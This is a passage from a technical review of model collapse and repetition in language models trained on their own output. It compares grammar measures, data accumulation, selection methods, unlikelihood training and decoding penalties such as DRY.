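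Guo and colleagues explain that quality filters tend to select common, less inventive text. This is plausible, because *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) describes how language models often treat frequent patterns as acceptable and rare ones as unacceptable. A filter with this bias would remove unusual sentences along with ungrammatical ones. Filtering also left a fifth less text to train on, which may have contributed to the loss.

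The experiment shows that selecting for acceptability can reduce variety, but it doesn't show whether the filter improved the grammar. Guo and colleagues used the classifier's scores only to choose stories and didn't report how the scores changed from round to round. They say that coherence declined but don't give a figure for it.

### Incoherent text with high variety scores

*Break Step*, the study of random seeds, has the clearest case of text breaking down while its variety score stays high. Even when every text had its own seed, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds. The table compares them with StableLM-2-1.6B, which did not. Perplexity is measured on the models' output using GPT-2 Large, a separate model that stayed the same throughout. Variety is again the share of distinct four-word sequences. A symbol run is at least six characters in a row that are not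 letters, digits or spaces.

| Model | Perplexity: start, then rounds 1 to 3 | Variety: start → round 3 | Texts with symbol runs: start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | 104, 386, 669, 319 | 0.998 → 0.996 | 1% → 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125, 211, 305, 325 | 0.961 → 0.981 | 4% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85, 138, 236, 300 | 0.933 → 0.992 | 2% → 19% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 94, 116, 132, 145 | 0.999 → 0.999 | 1–4% throughout |

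Granite's text was word salad by the second round. The Qwen models drifted more slowly into listing words and switching between languages, and their variety scores rose as they did.

By the third round, Granite's text had turned into loops of brackets and other punctuation. These are easy to predict, so its perplexity fell by half, which could be mistaken for a recovery. The variety score didn't detect the loops because every text still differed from every other. Granite's text was now both incoherent and repetitive, but neither measure alone would have shown this.

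The cause is unknown. The models sampled at temperature 1.0 with two penalties on repeated tokens, and either the temperature or the penalties could have worsened the grammar. The penalties can't be the whole explanation, because the other five models had the same penalties and only drifted slowly. The word salad was surely ungrammatical, but nobody counted grammar errors in any of the eight models' texts.

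### Direct tests of grammar

No well-known study of repeated training appears to have tracked grammar from round to round with an acceptability classifier, a standard grammar test or human ratings. The most widely used suitable method is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which contains 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, 2025). Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie" (*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, 2025). A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

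Because both sentences have nearly the same content, the test removes much of the influence of subject matter. Suppose a model gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.0004 and the incorrect one 0.0001. If further training makes both a hundred times less likely, the model's perplexity on the correct three-word sentence rises almost fivefold, but the model still passes.

Perplexity and knowledge of grammar can also vary separately in real models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compared transformers with an older type of neural network, after training both on text that lacked direct examples of the construction being tested. The two types scored 68.8% and 66.7% on BLiMP, a difference that chance could explain, although their perplexities differed. A rise in perplexity over several rounds of training therefore doesn't prove that a model's knowledge of grammar has declined.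 BLiMP is also limited, because a model might prefer the correct sentence in every pair and still make mistakes when it writes.

A strong model can also grade the text. *TinyStories* (2023), which introduced simple children's stories for training small models, asked GPT-4 to give separate marks for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) trained models on these stories over several rounds, but it defines visible collapse by perplexity.

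Briesch and colleagues checked every output in an artificial language made up of logical expressions. Very few expressions were malformed in any of the 50 rounds, even when the models ended up producing only one expression. A model can therefore lose all variety and still write grammatically. But this language has only seven symbols and a handful of rules, and there are far more ways to make a grammatical mistake in English.

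The closest test in natural language comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu, who tracked 200 English verbs, half of them irregular. Over ten rounds, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. Rare verbs changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round, while common forms such as "went" lasted much longer. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. The grammar itself changes by becoming more regular, much as a child says "goed" before learning "went".

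The 87% figure overstates the number of errors, though. Guo, Wu and Yiu chose irregular verbs whose forms vary, so some of the new regular forms may be acceptable, just as both "dreamed" and "dreamt" are. They also report that a parser could analyse at least 94% of the text in every round. That is weak evidence of good grammar, because automatic parsers can find a structure in almost any string of words. Neither result shows whether mistakes in agreement or word order became more common.

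## What keeps repetition from growing?

Developers can counter repetition when they collect data, choose which model-written text to train on, set the training objective, or generate text. Changing the data or the training changes the model's probabilities, so it can remove a tendency to repeat. A rule that applies only during generation doesn't change the model, so the repetition returns once the rule is off.

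### Keeping the old data

The most dramatic losses of variety occurred when each round's output replaced all the earlier text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares this with adding the output to a growing dataset. The researchers trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on the children's stories from *TinyStories*. Each model then wrote as many tokens of new stories as the original dataset contained, and a newly initialised model trained on the result. The table shows how well the smallest model predicted held-out original stories, with the reported losses converted to perplexity:

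| Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, old data kept | Fourth model, old data replaced | Tenth model, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |

When the researchers kept the old data, perplexity fell slightly even at temperature 0.3. The larger dataset alone doesn't explain this, because the fourth model's perplexity still rose to 8.8 when they replaced the old data with model-written sets that grew at the same rate.

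These results measure how well a model predicts the original stories, and a model trained on a mixture can do that well while still writing repetitive stories of its own. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps, but not that human writing in particular does.

The paper also proves a limit on the damage, for linear regression instead of language models. Each round fits a line to data, uses the line to produce new data with random noise added, and fits the next line. If E is the first model's expected error, the error of model n is:

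old data replaced: E × n

old data kept: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E × π²/6

When new data replaces the old, each round of training adds a squared error of E = σ²d / (T − d − 1), where d is the number of input variables, T is the number of examples per round and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the old data stays, the newest batch makes up 1/n of what model n trains on, which reduces the effect of its noise to 1/n and the squared error it adds to 1/n². After ten rounds, the total error is 10 times E with replacement and 1.55 times E with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.65 times E, however many rounds follow.

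The proof depends on noise that is equally likely to push the model in either direction. A low sampling temperature adds a bias that doesn't average out, so in the theory of Marchi and colleagues, one output can still come to dominate even though the original data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves deterministic decoding, such as greedy decoding, for future work.

Other theoretical work finds that the guarantee has conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

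Models trained on accumulated data can also lose rare content while their error stays low. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also describes an experiment with images of faces. The models trained on accumulated data still generated both men and women, but the people no longer seemed to wear glasses. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them. A language model might likewise still be able to predict an unusual phrase but almost never write it.

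### What counts as collapse

Researchers can look at the same result and disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some are based on the model's error on real data, and count any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit as collapse. Under others, a model collapses when it loses variety, rare content or whole categories, or when it produces content unlike anything in the original data. The last is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

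In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which Schaeffer co-wrote, treats the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the language models that Shumailov and colleagues trained. Those models' perplexity also levelled off, so they had not collapsed in the sense of error growing without limit, but they began to produce text that the original model would never have written.

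None of the eight definitions is repetition. A finding that a model has or hasn't collapsed therefore doesn't settle whether it repeats itself more.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many experiments are unrealistic. Existing text on the internet remains available after a model is trained, and developers of large models use more data, better filters and more computing power each time. They conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare content and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Their argument concerns pretraining, the initial training on huge collections of text. It applies less to fine-tuning, where developers sometimes use a dataset written entirely by a model, as with Alpaca.

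One of their arguments is that total collapse would be slow. If each model only learns the word frequencies in a sample from the previous model, the expected number of rounds before a single outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. They calculate that, with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But this calculation treats all text as one pool of outcomes, while a language model makes a separate prediction for each context. By the formula Seddik and colleagues derived, rare contexts can lose most of their variety within ten rounds.

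In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept that the catastrophic results often come from replacing all the data. They argue that losing rare content is serious in itself, because much of it belongs to people whose languages and dialects have little text online. Model-written text can more easily outnumber a small body of real text, and collecting more real text is expensive. They also cite a theoretical model in which cutting the error to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data, but a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge this model may be too pessimistic.

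The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both predict that rare content will disappear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* makes a stronger claim, that collapse is generally irreversible and can happen with even a small proportion of synthetic data. In the tweet experiment by Kovač and colleagues, a small share of model-written text did almost no harm, which is evidence against a general rule that small proportions cause collapse.

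### Choosing what to train on

Model-written text can improve a model if the text is better than what the model would otherwise write. An early example is *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, summarised 100 Reddit posts. People commented on each summary, and InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of it in response. Software then picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the original summaries and another on the chosen revisions.

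Human judges compared the results with summaries that the Reddit users had written of their own posts:

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's original summaries | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions | 51% |

Most of the improvement over plain GPT-3 came from training on summaries that nobody had selected. Selection and feedback may have added more, but with only 100 test posts, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. The original summaries also came from a better-trained model, so the fine-tuned model was learning from a teacher. Scheurer and colleagues did not measure repetition.

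A model can also improve by training on its own unselected output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on its own remaining answers without checking whether the code worked. The share of new contest problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models improved, by 2 to 13 percentage points.

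Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as a particular variable name. At a "fork", several tokens could begin a good solution. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but removes useful choices at forks, while a high temperature keeps those choices but makes errors at locks more likely.

Fine-tuning can improve both. Suppose the right token at a lock has probability 0.96, and four wrong ones have 0.01 each. At a fork, two good tokens have 0.60 and 0.36, and four bad ones have 0.01 each. Applying temperature 1.5 and then nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 leaves only the right token at the lock. At the fork, it leaves both good tokens, with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. A model that learns from such samples makes fewer mistakes at locks and chooses slightly more evenly at forks.

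Adjusting the original model's temperature couldn't achieve this; its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. Whether the training code is correct also seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 2.0 without cutting off the tail, about 62% of the answers contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. Fine-tuning on them still raised the score to 48.1%, provided that the fine-tuned model wrote its answers with the tail cut off.

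The share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in the share solved on the first attempt. This suggests that the model's attempts remained varied, though it doesn't measure repetition directly. The experiment also covered only one round and one kind of text. Prose has more places where several words could fit than places where only one does, and repeated truncation would keep narrowing the choice of words.

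Models can also select their own training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several answers to each question, judges them repeatedly, and trains on those it accepts. This improved results in mathematics, science and code.

Whether selection reduces repetition depends on the selection criterion. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, filtering for acceptable grammar made stories less varied. Jarvis and colleagues warn that filters meant to remove model-written text may also remove genuine but unusual language. A developer who wants less repetition should measure repetition in the selected text, since a filter for general quality could increase it.

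### Training on examples of what to avoid

Ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Welleck and colleagues argue that this objective is a main cause of repetition, because it pays little attention to which token ranks first and never tests the model on whole passages of its own writing. Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for tokens that the model should not choose:

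loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over a list of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with probability 0.4 adds 0.51 to the sum, while one with probability 0.04 adds only 0.04, so training concentrates on the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

In the simpler version, the list contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next token. The model can therefore still learn to repeat a name where the human writer did. But the list usually includes words like "the" and "of", so the penalty also discourages common words in general. Welleck and colleagues consider this an advantage, since models overuse them.

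A second version penalizes repetition in the model's own text. The model continues a human-written opening, and whenever its text repeats a word sequence, the penalty applies to the tokens in the repeat. Half the training updates apply this penalty, and the other half are ordinary training, which helps the model keep its general ability. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially.

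Welleck and colleagues report little change in perplexity after retraining. Human judges preferred the retrained model's beam-search text to text that the ordinary model produced with nucleus sampling or with a ban on repeated sequences. The retrained model also repeated itself less under greedy decoding with no rule against repetition, which is good evidence that the training weakened the model's tendency to repeat. Other training methods have had clearer drawbacks. For example, the repetition dropout that Li and colleagues tested made models worse at predicting human text.

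Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output that estimates, for every possible next token, whether choosing it would be acceptable. Software can label repeated sequences as unacceptable automatically, so this part can learn from the model's own repetitive text without human labels. During generation, the two outputs combine:

P(token) ∝ P(language model) × P(acceptable)^γ

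Suppose the language model gives a repeated word a probability of 0.5 and a new word 0.2, and their chances of being acceptable are 0.1 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.05 and 0.18, so greedy decoding now picks the new word. Setting γ to 0 restores the ordinary output, which suggests that DIRECTOR mostly hides the tendency to repeat. But the outputs that produce the two probabilities share most of their parameters, so training one can also change the other.

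Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had a model write many texts, scored them for an unwanted property such as repetition, and sorted them into groups from worst to best. Each group gets its own label, and the model learns to write that kind of text when given the label. A penalty on large changes keeps it close to the original model. The cycle then repeats, with the model writing under the best label, which users also always give it. The model still learns from its worst texts, but under other labels, so it may still be able to produce them, even if it rarely does so in use.

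These methods reduced offensive language with little loss of quality. With DIRECTOR, the share of replies that a classifier judged safe rose from 61% to 90%, while a score for overlap with human replies barely changed. Quark cut the chance that at least one of 25 texts was toxic from 52% to 3.5%, and the perplexity of its output under a larger model rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Repetition may be harder to train away, because it is often legitimate. Arora and colleagues describe Quark's success against repetition as only moderate, and suspect that the cause is the ordinary training objective at Quark's core.

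### Penalties during generation

Repetition, frequency and presence penalties all act on single tokens. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from the logit of every token already in the text, however often it has occurred. All three also penalise words and punctuation that any text needs to reuse. Blocking is stricter and prevents any sequence of a set length, such as four tokens, from appearing twice.

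DRY, the method in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, penalises a token only if it would continue a copy of an earlier passage:

new logit = old logit − λ × β^(n − L), if n ≥ L

Here n is the length of the longest passage at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed by the same token. L is the shortest match that counts, and λ and β control the strength. The tests used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2.

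In "the cat sat on the cat sat", the last three words match the first three. "On" came next the first time, so n, the length of the match, is 3 for "on". Its logit falls by 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4, which cuts its odds to about a quarter. "The" has occurred twice but gets no penalty, because it did not follow "sat". The penalty grows quickly as the match gets longer, cutting the odds by a factor of about 70 at n = 5 and almost ten billion at n = 8.

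DRY never penalises certain tokens, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, and it ends a match when it reaches one. In a test on tables and dialogues, DRY penalised necessary formatting at 28.4% of steps without these exceptions and at 1.2% with them.

The researchers tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using pure sampling and prompts of nine kinds, many designed to provoke loops. They measured verbatim continuation, the share of steps at which the new token extends a copy of at least four tokens. They then tested larger models, in a compressed form that can make repetition worse. The table also gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

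| Method | Verbatim continuation, small models | Distinct-4, small models | Verbatim continuation, Llama 70B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.958 | 0.088 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 0.969 | 0.065 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Blocking | 0.043 | 0.986 | 0.035 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.975 | 0.042 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

DRY nearly halved verbatim continuation in the small models and cut the rate in GPT-OSS-120B from 0.076 to 0.039. So without a penalty, large models still copy themselves, though less than most of the small ones. The presence penalty (0.112) and frequency penalty (0.097) did less than the repetition penalty. A control that changed logits at random, as often as DRY did, had almost no effect, so DRY's benefit comes from targeting copies.

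Blocking reduced copying most but lowered the GSM8K score by 11 percentage points, since solutions there often have to restate the same numbers and phrases. (A ban on repeated four-token sequences should have reduced the rate to zero, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't.) DRY didn't measurably lower scores on either test. In a blind comparison, human judges preferred DRY's handling of loops in 48% of cases and the unaided model's in 7%, and rated the rest as ties.

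DRY can also suppress repetition that a text needs. On prompts that called for refrains, names and repeated labels, it cut verbatim continuation by about half. It detects only exact copies within one text, so it can't stop a reasoning model from making the same point repeatedly in new words, or a model from naming the heroine Elara in story after story.

DRY and the other penalties hide a model's tendency to repeat but don't remove it. They could still affect later models if developers train on the resulting text. In the multi-round experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, an ordinary repetition penalty made the models worse. DRY would not penalize most reused tokens, so it is a better candidate for the same test.
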